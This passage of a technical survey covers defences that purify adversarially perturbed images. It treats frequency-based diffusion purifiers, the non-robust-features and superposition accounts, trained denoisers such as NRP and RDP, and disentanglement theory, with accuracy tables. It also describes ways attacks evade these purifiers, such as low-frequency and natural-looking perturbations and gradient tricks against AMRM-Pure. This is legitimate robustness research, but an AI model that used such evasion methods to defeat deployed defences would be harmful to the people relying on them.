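F(u, v) = Σ x(h, w) · e^(−2πi(uh/H + vw/W))

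where the sum runs over all pixels (h, w). The coefficient is a complex number. Its size, the amplitude, gives the strength of the stripes, and its angle, the phase, gives their position. The transform loses no information, so one can always convert back.

The transform alone does not separate the image from the perturbation. Because it is linear, each coefficient of x' is the sum of the corresponding coefficients of x and δ, so there is still one equation with two unknowns, at each frequency instead of each pixel. Separation would be easier if images and perturbations occupied different frequencies. If clean images had only low frequencies and perturbations only high ones, they would lie in orthogonal subspaces, and deleting the high frequencies would recover the clean image exactly.

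Some measurements seem to show that perturbations affect high frequencies most. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared clean and attacked images across several networks, attacks and perturbation budgets. The damage to both amplitude and phase rose fairly steadily with frequency. In *MANI-Pure*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the spectra of attacked images match those of clean images at low and middle frequencies but diverge at high ones. Bai and colleagues cite a similar pattern in support of their two-branch purifier.

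δ can do more damage at high frequencies without being concentrated there, because natural images are much weaker at those frequencies. Suppose that δ adds a wave of amplitude 10 at every frequency. The phase shifts by at most 0.6 degrees where the image has an amplitude of 1,000, but by up to 30 degrees where the image has an amplitude of 20.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found roughly this even spread in PGD perturbations of a normally trained network. The perturbations were high-frequency only by comparison with natural images. The paper argues that adversarial examples are not strictly a high-frequency phenomenon, although *MANI-Pure* cites it as showing that perturbations often concentrate in high-frequency, low-magnitude regions.

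### Purifiers built on the frequency claim

FreqPure, the method of Pei and colleagues, modifies diffusion purification. An ordinary diffusion purifier adds random noise to x' to drown the perturbation, then uses a generative network to remove the noise in steps. The noise damages every frequency, including the low ones that the attack has barely touched. FreqPure tries to protect those. At each step the network produces a provisional clean image, x̂, and FreqPure replaces its low-frequency amplitudes with those of the attacked image:

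A_new = H · A(x') + (1 − H) · A(x̂)

A stands for the amplitudes, and H is 1 below a chosen cut-off frequency and 0 above it. Attacks disturb phase at all frequencies, so copying the phases would bring back some of the perturbation. FreqPure instead keeps the low-frequency phases of x̂ within a fixed margin of those of x'. It separates the image from the perturbation only in a weak sense, because it relies on an assumption about where the perturbation lies, without a model of its appearance.

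MANI-Pure adds a change to the noise itself. It divides the spectrum of x' into bands (eight worked best), takes the average amplitude Mᵢ in each, and gives the band a weight

wᵢ = 1 / (Mᵢ^γ + c)

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With γ = 1.8, a band one-tenth as strong as another gets about 63 times the weight. An inverse transform turns the weights into a map of how much noise to add at each pixel, and FreqPure then handles the denoising. On one measure of the difference between distributions, the resulting noise was closer to actual perturbations than uniform noise was (0.16 against 0.50, where lower is closer).

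The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and WideResNet-28-10, a common classifier. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks.

| Defence | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues | 90.1% | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| FreqPure | 92.2% | 59.4% | 77.4% |
| MANI-Pure | 92.6% | 61.3% | 78.7% |
| An adversarially trained network | 88.5% | 65.9% | 63.4% |

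The lower of the two attack scores is the relevant measure of robustness. On that measure, the frequency-based purifiers reach 59.4% and 61.3%, slightly better than the older diffusion purifier and slightly worse than adversarial training at 63.4%. These differences are small for a test on 512 images, where the standard error is about two points. On ImageNet, at 4/255, FreqPure reached 59.8% under PGD, while the adversarially trained networks in the comparison reached at most 39.1%. The frequency steps seem to help, since FreqPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack fell from 77.4% to 71.7% without them.

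MANI-Pure's results are far higher. With CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, as the classifier, it scored 91.0% on CIFAR-10 under PGD and 92.2% under AutoAttack. FreqPure also scored 90.2% under PGD in this setting, so most of the gain did not come from MANI-Pure's adaptive noise. The attack may have been too weak, since it used ten PGD steps where Pei and colleagues used 200. In the ℓ2 version of the test, CLIP with no defence kept 55.9% accuracy under PGD but 0% under AutoAttack. However, the MANI-Pure paper varied the number of steps and found little effect on purified images. The WideResNet comparison has a related problem, because the figures for rival purifiers match those published for 200 steps, while the paper gives ten as its own setting. Pei and colleagues concede that computing gradients through such purifiers quickly and accurately is still difficult, which makes all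 these scores less certain.

*FMVP* (2026), which describes a purifier for video, still claims that high-frequency components often carry or amplify adversarial patterns, and it criticizes earlier methods for failing to suppress them.

### The spectrum depends on the data and the network

Much of the evidence for the claim that perturbations are high-frequency comes from CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a network's output. These were high for normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, but low to middle for ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet. The networks also differed in how much they relied on low frequencies. When the researchers deleted 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy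 dropped by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. They think the early success of blurring and JPEG compression led people to conclude too quickly that perturbations must be high-frequency.

The frequency of perturbations also depends on how the network is trained. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020), perturbations against a CIFAR-10 network were low-frequency early in training and became higher-frequency and smaller later. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training instead shifts perturbations towards low frequencies, so that their spectrum resembles that of natural images.

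The most direct test of filtering as a defence comes from Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed, so it had to rely on the low ones. It scored 92.03% on clean images but 0.05% under a 20-step PGD attack. An adversarially trained network scored 51.69% under the same attack. The perturbations had become more concentrated in the low frequencies, because an attacker who follows the gradient finds whichever frequencies the network is sensitive to.

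An attacker can also choose low frequencies. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) did this against the leading ImageNet defences from a 2017 competition. These defences placed a preprocessing step in front of an adversarially trained network. The preprocessing gave almost no benefit, even though the attack did not account for it. But the perturbations were visible at the competition's budget of 16/255, and the effect did not appear on CIFAR-10.

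Dividing the spectrum more finely has not isolated the perturbation. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used wavelets, which record where in the picture each frequency occurs. Most of the perturbation lay in the upper part of the low-frequency band, but no choice of wavelet separated it completely from the image. In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025), attacks on pixels, phases and amplitudes left different mixtures of high- and low-frequency distortion in the same network. Diffusion purification still did better than adversarial training on average, so a purifier can be useful even without a correct account of which frequencies the perturbation occupies.

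One experiment suggests that perturbations concentrate in the frequencies that carry information about the class. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) reversed the frequencies of CIFAR-10 images, turning coarse structure into fine detail and vice versa, and adversarially trained a network on them. The spectrum of the perturbations reversed too.

### Perturbations as evidence for another class

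Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a general account of why this happens. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least some ρ > 0, meaning that its value tends to agree with the label.
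- A useful feature is robust if the average stays above some γ > 0 even when an attacker picks the worst allowed δ for each image.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. The tiny coordinate in Prach and Lampert's constructed problem is an extreme case. The argument then has four steps:

1. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it and whether or not it is robust.
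2. Standard image datasets contain useful features that are not robust.
3. Networks trained on these datasets therefore come to rely on some of them.
4. An attacker can reverse those features with a small δ, so the perturbation contains real evidence for the wrong class.

This would also explain transfer attacks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the second, more surprising step by training a network on images that look mislabelled to a person. For each photograph, they picked another class and computed a small perturbation that made a standard network classify the image as that class. They then added the perturbed image to the training set under the new label, so a perturbed photograph of a cat might be labelled "dog". A new network trained on this set assigned the true labels to ordinary, unaltered test photographs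 with good accuracy. If the perturbations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the second could not have learned anything from them that helped it classify clean images.

The experiment has two versions. In the first, the wrong label is random, so the visible content is almost useless for predicting it. In the second, the wrong label follows a fixed rule, such as labelling every cat "dog", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call clean cats dogs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that networks can learn the non-robust features even in the second version.

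In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues adjusted an unrelated image until it produced activations similar to those of x in a standard network's last hidden layer. The result still looked mostly like the unrelated image, but they gave it x's label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 82.3% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on such images. This classifier had almost no robustness. When the images came from an adversarially trained network instead, ordinary training gave 85.4% accuracy and a fair amount of robustness. Networks with a different architecture from the original gave the same results, so the images were not merely encoding one network's weights.

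### How far the features account goes

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that others have constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. Such a perturbation contains no real evidence for any class, so a purifier could remove it without losing anything that helps to recognise clean images.

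Li and colleagues dispute that non-robust features are useful in any deep sense. They trained networks in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise as diffusion models do. They tested how well a simple classifier performed using what each network had learned, and scored it as a fraction of the result from ordinary images. In the worst of the four, non-robust features scored 0.307 on CIFAR-10 and 0.134 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 0.791 and 0.672 for robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training, much like a planted pattern that triggers a label.

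This may help purifiers somewhat, because a model that learns about images without labels may represent these shortcuts poorly and lose them while rebuilding the picture. But unlike a planted pattern, the shortcuts occur in unaltered photographs and predict the correct labels there. The robust features were also less secure than they had seemed. Networks trained on them showed only limited robustness under AutoAttack, so the distinction between the two kinds of feature is not sharp.

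Zhang and colleagues found that some perturbations contain features by themselves. They studied universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network when added to most images. When the pattern was designed to make the network predict "sea lion", the logits for the attacked image correlated strongly with those for the pattern alone and hardly at all with those for the clean image, so the photograph effectively acted as noise. Universal perturbations should be easier to separate than ordinary ones, because the same pattern recurs and a defender could learn to recognise it. The ordinary perturbation in their earlier test did not contain such features by itself. That does not contradict Ilyas and colleagues, whose networks learned from whole attacked images.

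Two papers from 2025 trace the weakness to how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, ResNet-18 chooses among 1,000 ImageNet classes using only 512 numbers. The features then cannot all have perpendicular directions, an arrangement known as superposition, and each one picks up some interference from others:

measured strength of feature j = aⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

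Here aᵢ is the true activity of feature i, vᵢ is its unit-length direction, and the sum runs over all features other than j. Natural images activate few features at a time, so the sum stays small. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), an attacker can activate combinations that never occur in natural data. If fifty features each have an activity of 0.2 and an overlap of 0.1 with feature j, they raise its measured strength by 1, as much as a full activation, even if feature j is absent. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) supports this account, reporting that attacked images activated many interfering features at once in ordinary networks but not in robust ones, and that average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary networks.

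If superposition is the main cause, the perturbation produces an unnatural combination of features that a defence could detect. But the combination appears in the activations of a particular network, so a purifier that works only on pixels may be unable to detect it. The two accounts are compatible, since the fifty small activations could themselves come from faint but genuine features.

### What counts as the clean content

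An attacker might add to a photograph of a cat a faint texture that is common in photographs of dogs. In an untouched photograph of a dog, the same texture is part of the clean image, so a purifier that deletes it everywhere will lose real information, possibly a lot of it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet pictures containing only high frequencies that people can barely see, and it still classified images correctly more than half the time.

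The word "clean" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the texture itself. It could mean what people see. The purifier may then discard every faint feature, including those the camera recorded, and the classifier has to work without them. This could restore the right label but not the original image. "Clean" could instead mean the original file. The purifier must then keep the dog texture in the dog picture and remove it from the cat picture, which may be possible when the rest of the picture clearly shows a cat. But if some real cats also have the texture, added texture differs from natural texture only in the history of the file, which the pixels don't contain.

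Bayes' rule makes the difficulty more precise. After seeing x', a defender should judge each candidate clean image x by

P(x | x') ∝ p(x) · q(x' | x)

where p(x) is how common x is among clean images, and q(x' | x) is how likely x is to reach the defender as x', whether through an attack or because nobody changed it. An image prior supplies p. If x' is about as plausible a photograph as the original, p gives no reason to prefer one to the other, and the decision rests entirely on assumptions about the attacker.

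### Perturbations along the set of natural images

The hardest perturbation to separate is one that turns a natural image into another natural image, for example with slightly different light, a slightly turned head or slightly darker fur. An attacker can search such changes for one that stays within the perturbation budget and makes the classifier fail. The resulting image contains no noise, unusual frequencies or unnatural combination of features.

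As a simple example, brightening a whole picture by 8/255 uses the full ℓ∞ budget, but the result looks like the same photograph with a slightly longer exposure. Except where values were already near the maximum, the change lies entirely at frequency zero, where the coefficient represents average brightness. FreqPure would copy it from x' into the output. Most classifiers probably tolerate this change, but an attacker can choose from many others and combine them.

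Thaker and colleagues' GAN-based method is vulnerable to such changes if its generator can reproduce them. Any purifier that leaves natural images unchanged is also vulnerable, because it returns x' unchanged and the classifier makes the same mistake. This is a particular concern for diffusion purifiers, because they are trained to produce natural-looking images and x' already looks natural.

The correct label may still be recoverable if the classes are more than 2ε apart, as they are in the datasets that Yang and colleagues measured. In that case the problem is in the classifier, and the obvious remedy is to retrain it, although purification was meant to avoid retraining.

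## Networks trained on pairs of clean and attacked images

When pixels alone cannot separate an image from a perturbation, the defender needs assumptions about the attacker, which a neural network can learn from examples. The defender attacks a collection of ordinary photographs and trains a network to turn each attacked copy, x', back into its original, x. In Bayes' rule, the photographs supply p(x), how common each image is, and the training attack supplies q(x' | x), how likely the attack is to turn x into x'. The defender also knows the true perturbation for each pair, δ = x' − x. But if a real attacker uses a different method, the network will have learned the wrong q.

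### How a small pixel error grows

The obvious way to train such a network is to minimise pixel error. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, tried this on ImageNet. Their network outputs an estimate of the perturbation, δ̂, and subtracts it from the input:

x̂ = x' − δ̂

This denoiser is, in form, a separation method. The authors tested it on attacks against Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They call some of these attacks white-box, but the attacker did not know about the denoiser, so the test was gray-box. At ε = 16/255, the denoiser removed about 62% of the average pixel error, but the classifier's accuracy on attacked images fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. A simpler network left more than twice as much pixel error but raised that accuracy to 36.7%, although it lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.7%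 to 58.3%.

Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted-sum argument helps to explain this. The shift in a weighted-sum score is proportional to the perturbation, so a denoiser that removes 62% of the perturbation at every pixel leaves 38% of the shift. On a 224×224 colour image, that is still about 150 times the typical effect of random noise at the full budget. *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) adds that, in this linear case, the location of the remaining perturbation makes no difference on average. Halving the perturbation everywhere leaves the attacker as much influence as removing it completely from half the pixels.

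Real classifiers have many layers, and Liao and colleagues measured the error at each one:

E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

Here f_l(x) is the output of layer l for image x. They averaged this over 30 attacked images. At the pixel level, the denoised images had much less error than the attacked ones. By the top layer, their error had grown almost as large as that of the attacked images, and far larger than the error from random noise. Liao and colleagues call this error amplification. A pixel loss cannot prevent it, because the loss penalises errors of the same size equally, whether or not they are harmful.

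### Training on the classifier's response

Their solution was to keep the network and change the loss. The high-level representation guided denoiser minimises

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

where l is now a layer near the top of the classifier. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and the gradient passes back through them to the denoiser. One version compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer, and another compares the logits. Neither needs labels, because the classifier's response to the clean image serves as the target.

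For training, Liao and colleagues attacked 30,000 photographs in seven ways, using FGSM and a repeated version of it on three networks. A denoiser trained with the logit loss raised accuracy on the 16/255 attacks from 13.8% to 69.2%, and accuracy on clean images was 76.2%. The same denoiser protected a different classifier, a ResNet, nearly as well as a denoiser trained for it (71.7% against 72.9%). In a separate test on 250 classes absent from the training pairs, accuracy was 65.7%. An entry based on the method won a 2017 competition with 107 teams, but attackers who took the denoiser into account later broke the defence.

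The denoised images, however, were further from the originals than the attacked images had been. When Liao and colleagues plotted δ̂ against δ, the two were strongly correlated, but the points were widely scattered and the fitted slope was above 1. They conclude that the denoiser removes some of the perturbation and adds a new one that favours the correct label. So it recovers labels while making the image worse, and its δ̂ is a poor estimate of what the attacker added. (Gong and colleagues' denoiser, CDD-RED, trains on pixel error and label agreement together.)

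### Training attacks that need no labels

The guided denoiser needs a particular classifier to define its loss, and a chosen list of attacks to make its training images. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced both with an older ImageNet network, VGG, which they used only to extract features. Their training attack looks for the image within the budget whose VGG features differ most from those of the original:

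maximise ‖F(x') − F(x)‖ subject to ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε

F(x) is the output of one of VGG's middle layers. At x' = x the distance is zero and the attacker has no direction to follow, so the search starts from x plus a little random noise. Naseer and colleagues chose this attack because they had found that perturbations that distort features more also transfer better to other networks. Used on its own at 16/255, the attack cut the accuracy of Inception-ResNet v2 from 100% to 14.1% without access to that network.

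The Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) is trained to undo these attacks. Its loss combines feature error, pixel error and a term that rewards realistic texture. Unlike Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser, NRP has no shortcut that adds the input to the output, because a shortcut could let the perturbation through. It therefore has to generate the whole image, which may be why it degrades clean images more. In Bai and colleagues' later comparison, a classifier's accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 97.2% with the guided denoiser and to 94.9% with NRP.

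Because NRP is trained without labels, it can also protect models that do other tasks. One attack at 16/255 reduced an object detector's score from 59.9 to 8.1, and NRP raised it to 50.3, although it also lowered the score on clean images to 54.4. The choice of training attack mattered a lot. When Naseer and colleagues trained the same network to remove Gaussian noise, it did little against strong transfer attacks. Training on FGSM images worked somewhat better, and training on the feature attack worked best.

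### Representation Disentangled Purification

Bai and colleagues keep this kind of training attack and add a second network to model the perturbation. They call the method Representation Disentangled Purification (RDP). Training goes as follows:

1. PGD finds an image x' within 16/255 of x whose VGG features differ as much as possible from those of x.
2. The purifier, P, encodes x' as a list of numbers (its code) and decodes this into a purified image, P(x').
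3. A second network, the reconstructor R, makes its own code from x'. Its decoder receives both codes and has to rebuild the attacked image, perturbation included.

If the purifier's code contains only the clean picture, R can rebuild x' only by putting the perturbation into its own code. The purifier has four losses, listed here with their weights:

- **Feature loss (1):** ‖F(P(x')) − F(x)‖₁. The purified image must produce the same VGG features as the clean one. This counters error amplification.
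- **Pixel loss (0.01):** ‖P(x') − x‖₁. The purified image must also be close to the original in its colour values, which the guided denoiser's loss did not require.
- **Latent loss (0.1):** ‖P_enc(x') − P_enc(x)‖₁, where P_enc is the purifier's encoder. The clean and attacked images must have the same code, which leaves no room in it for the perturbation.
- **Adversarial loss (0.0001):** Another network learns to tell purified images from clean ones, and the purifier learns to make that difficult. This encourages natural texture.

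The reconstructor has a feature loss and a pixel loss that compare R(x') with x'. At test time only the purifier runs.

The second branch can therefore help only by changing what the purifier learns. Purification got worse when Bai and colleagues removed this branch, so the rebuilding losses presumably train the purifier's encoder as well as the reconstructor. Read literally, the published algorithm rules this out, because it trains the purifier on its own losses and only the reconstructor on the rebuilding losses. If the rebuilding losses do train the encoder, they conflict with the purifier's own losses. Anything in the first code that helps to rebuild x' lowers the rebuilding losses, including the perturbation, which the purifier's own losses have to keep out.

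### Results against transfer and white-box attacks

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a version of Inception-ResNet v2 that had already undergone adversarial training. Bai and colleagues computed the attacks on an ensemble of other networks and relied on them transferring to this one. MI-FGSM is an iterative attack that carries over part of each step's direction to the next. DIM also resizes and pads the image at random, and TI-DIM is designed to produce a perturbation that still works when the image shifts. SI-NI-TI-DIM adds rescaled copies of the image and a different form of momentum. The table gives error rates at ε = 16/255.

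| Defence | FGSM | MI-FGSM | DIM | TI-DIM | SI-NI-TI-DIM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser | 4.0% | 17.1% | 25.5% | 68.2% | 16.0% | 26.2% |
| NRP | 11.1% | 18.5% | 25.9% | 31.5% | 18.1% | 21.0% |
| RDP | 5.5% | 13.1% | 16.7% | 26.2% | 13.0% | 14.9% |

RDP's average is clearly the best, but the abstract makes the gain look larger than it is. According to the abstract, RDP reduces the success rate of ensemble attacks from 61.7% to 14.9%. The first figure equals the average error of a super-resolution defence, the worst of the nine other defences in the full comparison. Compared with NRP, the best of the nine, the reduction is from 21.0% to 14.9%.

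None of these attacks accounted for the purifier. In a second test, the attacker trained NRP as a stand-in for RDP and used BPDA to attack through it. The largest drop in accuracy was from 71.5% to 64.6%, on one network. This is still a transfer attack, since the attacker never used RDP's own weights.

Bai and colleagues also ran a white-box attack on RDP and a ResNet-152 classifier together. RDP kept 71.3% accuracy at 16/255, compared with 65.6% for NRP and 55.7% for an adversarially trained network. This may not be close to RDP's true robust accuracy, because the attack had only ten steps and was targeted at one particular wrong class, when any wrong class would have counted as a success. The defence also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 13 of the 255 colour steps. The paper does not mention using EOT to average over this noise, as an attacker should. It also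 gives no white-box score without the noise, so some of the 71.3% may come from the noise smoothing the perturbation away.

The abstract also says that RDP "restores the perturbed images perfectly". The evidence is a set of error maps, pictures of the difference between purified and clean images, in which RDP's errors look the smallest. These maps suggest that RDP returns an image close to the clean one, but they do not show exact recovery. The paper does not report PSNR or SSIM, two standard measures of image similarity, and the table measures only how often RDP recovers the right label.

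### Whether the two codes are disentangled

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "disentangled". Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the usual intuition that when one underlying factor in the data changes, such as the position of an object, one part of the code should change. They prove that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled images without assumptions about both the model and the data.

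The case of two factors shows why. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and each follows the standard bell curve, and a decoder turns them into images. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The u's are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. Each u mixes both z's, but a second decoder could convert u back to z and draw the same images, so it is impossible to tell from the images whether z or u contains the true factors. The theorem extends this to any larger number of independent factors with a probability density, and shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and without labels the researchers could not tell which models were good.

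(An image and its perturbation are not independent, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors.)

Pairs supply some of the missing information, because x and x' show the same picture and differ only in δ. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, use the term match pairing for supervision that identifies which factors two examples share but doesn't give their values. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) proves that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, pairs with shared factors are enough to get around the impossibility result. RDP gets even more information from its pairs, since it can use x itself as the target.

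This specifies what the purifier's code should contain, at least for the training attack, but not what the reconstructor's code should contain. The reconstructor receives the whole attacked image, and none of its losses penalises storing all of that image in its code. It could then rebuild x' perfectly without using the purifier's code.

Shu and colleagues divide disentanglement into two properties and show that neither implies the other. For RDP they would be:

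- **Consistency:** With the first code fixed, changing the second never changes the picture's content.
- **Restrictiveness:** With the second code fixed, changing the first never changes the perturbation.

In a swap test, Bai and colleagues kept the second code of one attacked image, replaced the first with random noise, and displayed the reconstructor's output. They say the result shows that RDP disentangles content from perturbation. At most, it bears on restrictiveness, for one image judged by eye. Random noise is also not the code of any photograph, so the reconstructor's output may be little guide to its normal behaviour. A better test would combine the first code of one photograph with the second code of another, measure whether the output is the first photograph plus the other's perturbation, and repeat this over many pairs.

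The second code matters less for the defence itself, because RDP discards it. The purifier can succeed as long as the first code keeps the image and leaves out the perturbation. But the reconstructor's output may not reliably show what the attacker added.

### Splitting features inside the classifier

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement*, apply the same idea to the classifier's features. They start with a normally trained network and fine-tune it on PGD attacks. Write h for the output of the last hidden layer for an attacked image, which is a list of 512 numbers in ResNet-18. Two matrices, D₁ and D₂, turn it into two codes:

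f₁ = D₁h

f₂ = D₂h

The "confused" code, f₂, learns to predict the most likely wrong class. The "intrinsic" code, f₁, learns to predict the right class, to point away from f₂, and to match the original network's features for the clean image. After training, the developer multiplies D₁ into the classifier's final layer and discards D₂. The method produces no image, so it can recover only the label. It also requires changing the classifier, which purifiers are meant to avoid.

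On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way scored 84.9% on clean images and 47.4% under AutoAttack. Plain fine-tuning gave 83.9% and 45.5%. Adding the two codes without matching the original features gave 46.9% under AutoAttack, so the split seems to add about 1.4 points. TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, did slightly better under attack on this network (48.5%) but worse on a larger one (49.2%, against 51.6% for this method). These scores are easier to trust than those for purifiers, because the finished model is an ordinary classifier with gradients that an attack can use.

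The confused code contains much besides the perturbation. Depending on the network and dataset, it was enough on its own to classify between 36% and 63% of clean images correctly. In one CIFAR-100 test, its accuracy was 62.8%, about six points below the intrinsic code's. This may be because the two codes contain the same information. D₁ and D₂ are square matrices, and if both are invertible then f₂ = D₂D₁⁻¹f₁, so each code determines the other. Training may change which information the final layer can use easily, but it need not put different information into the two codes.

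### Hiding patches from the purifier

Liu and colleagues' purifier, IMPure, cuts the attacked image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, divides these into groups, and rebuilds each group mainly from the others. Less of a patch's own perturbation then reaches the output, which matters if even a small remainder is enough to fool a classifier.

Completely blanking out the patches removed too much of the picture. It gave the worst results on clean images and against most attacks, so the final version adds noise to the patches and their features instead. Because similar-looking patches elsewhere may still carry similar perturbations, Liu and colleagues mix some of the attacked image back into the purified one during training, before they compute the feature loss. This trains the network to compensate for leftover perturbation, much as the guided denoiser does.

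IMPure was tested on nine attacks, again not designed to defeat this purifier, all with a budget of 16/255. It raised the accuracy of Inception v3 under PGD from 0.04% to 75.0%, compared with 60.8% for the best competing method. The lowest accuracy with IMPure in these tests was 58.5%. The test used only photographs that the classifier had originally labelled correctly, but the classifier mislabelled 12.7% of the unattacked versions after purification.

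### Dependence on the training attacks

IMPure had trained on all nine of those attacks. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their denoiser's ability depends on how representative the training set is. In the RDP comparison, for example, the guided denoiser, which had trained on many FGSM images, had the lowest error on FGSM (4.0%) but an error of 68.2% on TI-DIM. Without TI-DIM, its average error would have been about 16%, lower than NRP's at about 18%.

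When Liu and colleagues trained on only FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, accuracy on two of the omitted attacks fell from 68.4% to 62.3% and from 57.5% to 47.5%. But this version trained for 30 passes through the data instead of 100, and its accuracy also fell by two to four points on PGD and MI-FGSM, which were in its training set. Shorter training therefore probably explains some of the loss. (The FGSM score in this test is identical to the clean score, so it may be a mistake.) The omitted attacks were also closely related to the included ones, so the test gives little evidence about how the defence would handle a very different kind of attack.

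RDP's training attack uses one norm, one maximum budget and the features of one network, although Bai and colleagues say that RDP makes no assumption about potential attacks. RDP does not train on a list of known attacks, and it performed more steadily than NRP or the guided denoiser when they varied the test budget from 1/255 to 16/255. NRP is trained in a similar way to RDP, and later attackers have found perturbations that it handles less well. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) reports that its attack consistently raised the success rate against both convolutional networks and vision transformers protected by NRP.

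### Purifying without attacked training images

A purifier can avoid this dependence by learning only from ordinary images. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses networks that learn to fill in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. These networks compute attention weights, which determine how much each visible patch contributes to each hidden one. Dou and colleagues found that even faint perturbations change these weights a lot and make the filled-in patches worse. They also proved a lower bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the squared change in the weights.

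Their purifier, AMRM-Pure, therefore adjusts the attacked image until the network can fill in its hidden patches well. Each step is

x ← x − λ · sign(∇ₓL_rec(x))

where L_rec is the reconstruction error and λ is the step size, and a limit keeps the total change small. This is PGD run in the defender's favour. However, a low reconstruction error does not show that the image is clean. A flat grey picture would be very easy to fill in. The limit on the total change prevents anything so extreme, but the steps could still remove texture along with the perturbation.

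A second version fine-tunes the network with a classification loss, which helps considerably. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 for the versions built on a diffusion model. "PGD with EOT" means 200 steps, each averaged over 20 random draws. The last column gives results for the comparison's best adversarially trained network, which used a million extra training images.

| Dataset | Basic, PGD with EOT | Fine-tuned, PGD with EOT | Fine-tuned, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
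|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.6% | 62.1% | 75.8% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 29.9% | 40.1% | 35.7% |
| SVHN | 46.6% | 55.9% | 66.1% | 61.9% |

These are strong results for a purifier. ADBM and ADDT, two 2025 methods that fine-tune diffusion models, scored 47.7% and 55.8% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT, though ADBM used a different classifier. Dou and colleagues also conclude from the AutoAttack scores that AMRM-Pure outperforms adversarial training, but they cite evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers. Under PGD with EOT, the fine-tuned version scores lower than the adversarially trained network on all three datasets, although the gap on CIFAR-10 is too small to mean much with 512 test images.

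Even the stronger attack may not account for how the purifier responds to changes in the image. Each purification step uses only the sign of a gradient, and the derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere. The exact gradient through the purifier is therefore the same as if it returned its input unchanged, which is the approximation BPDA makes. An attacker could account for the purifier's response by replacing the sign with a smooth function.

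## Estimating the image and the perturbation together from a model of natural images

A defender can write down the general form of how an attack changes a picture, then estimate the unknown details and the clean image together for each input. The image prior needs only ordinary photographs, so the defender doesn't have to train a network on attacked images. This approach also covers attacks that are not small additions, such as blurring a picture, warping it or covering part of it. An attacker can do these things physically, for example with a printed patch or an optical film.

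### Separation as inference

Let T be the type of change, and let δ now stand for the numbers that specify it, such as the strength and direction of a blur. The attacked image is

x' = T(x, δ)

and the additive case is T(x, δ) = x + δ. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each pair once the defender has seen x':

P(x, δ | x') = p(x) · p(δ) · p(x' | x, δ) / p(x')

The denominator is the same for every pair, so the most probable pair maximises

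log p(x) + log p(δ) + log p(x' | x, δ)

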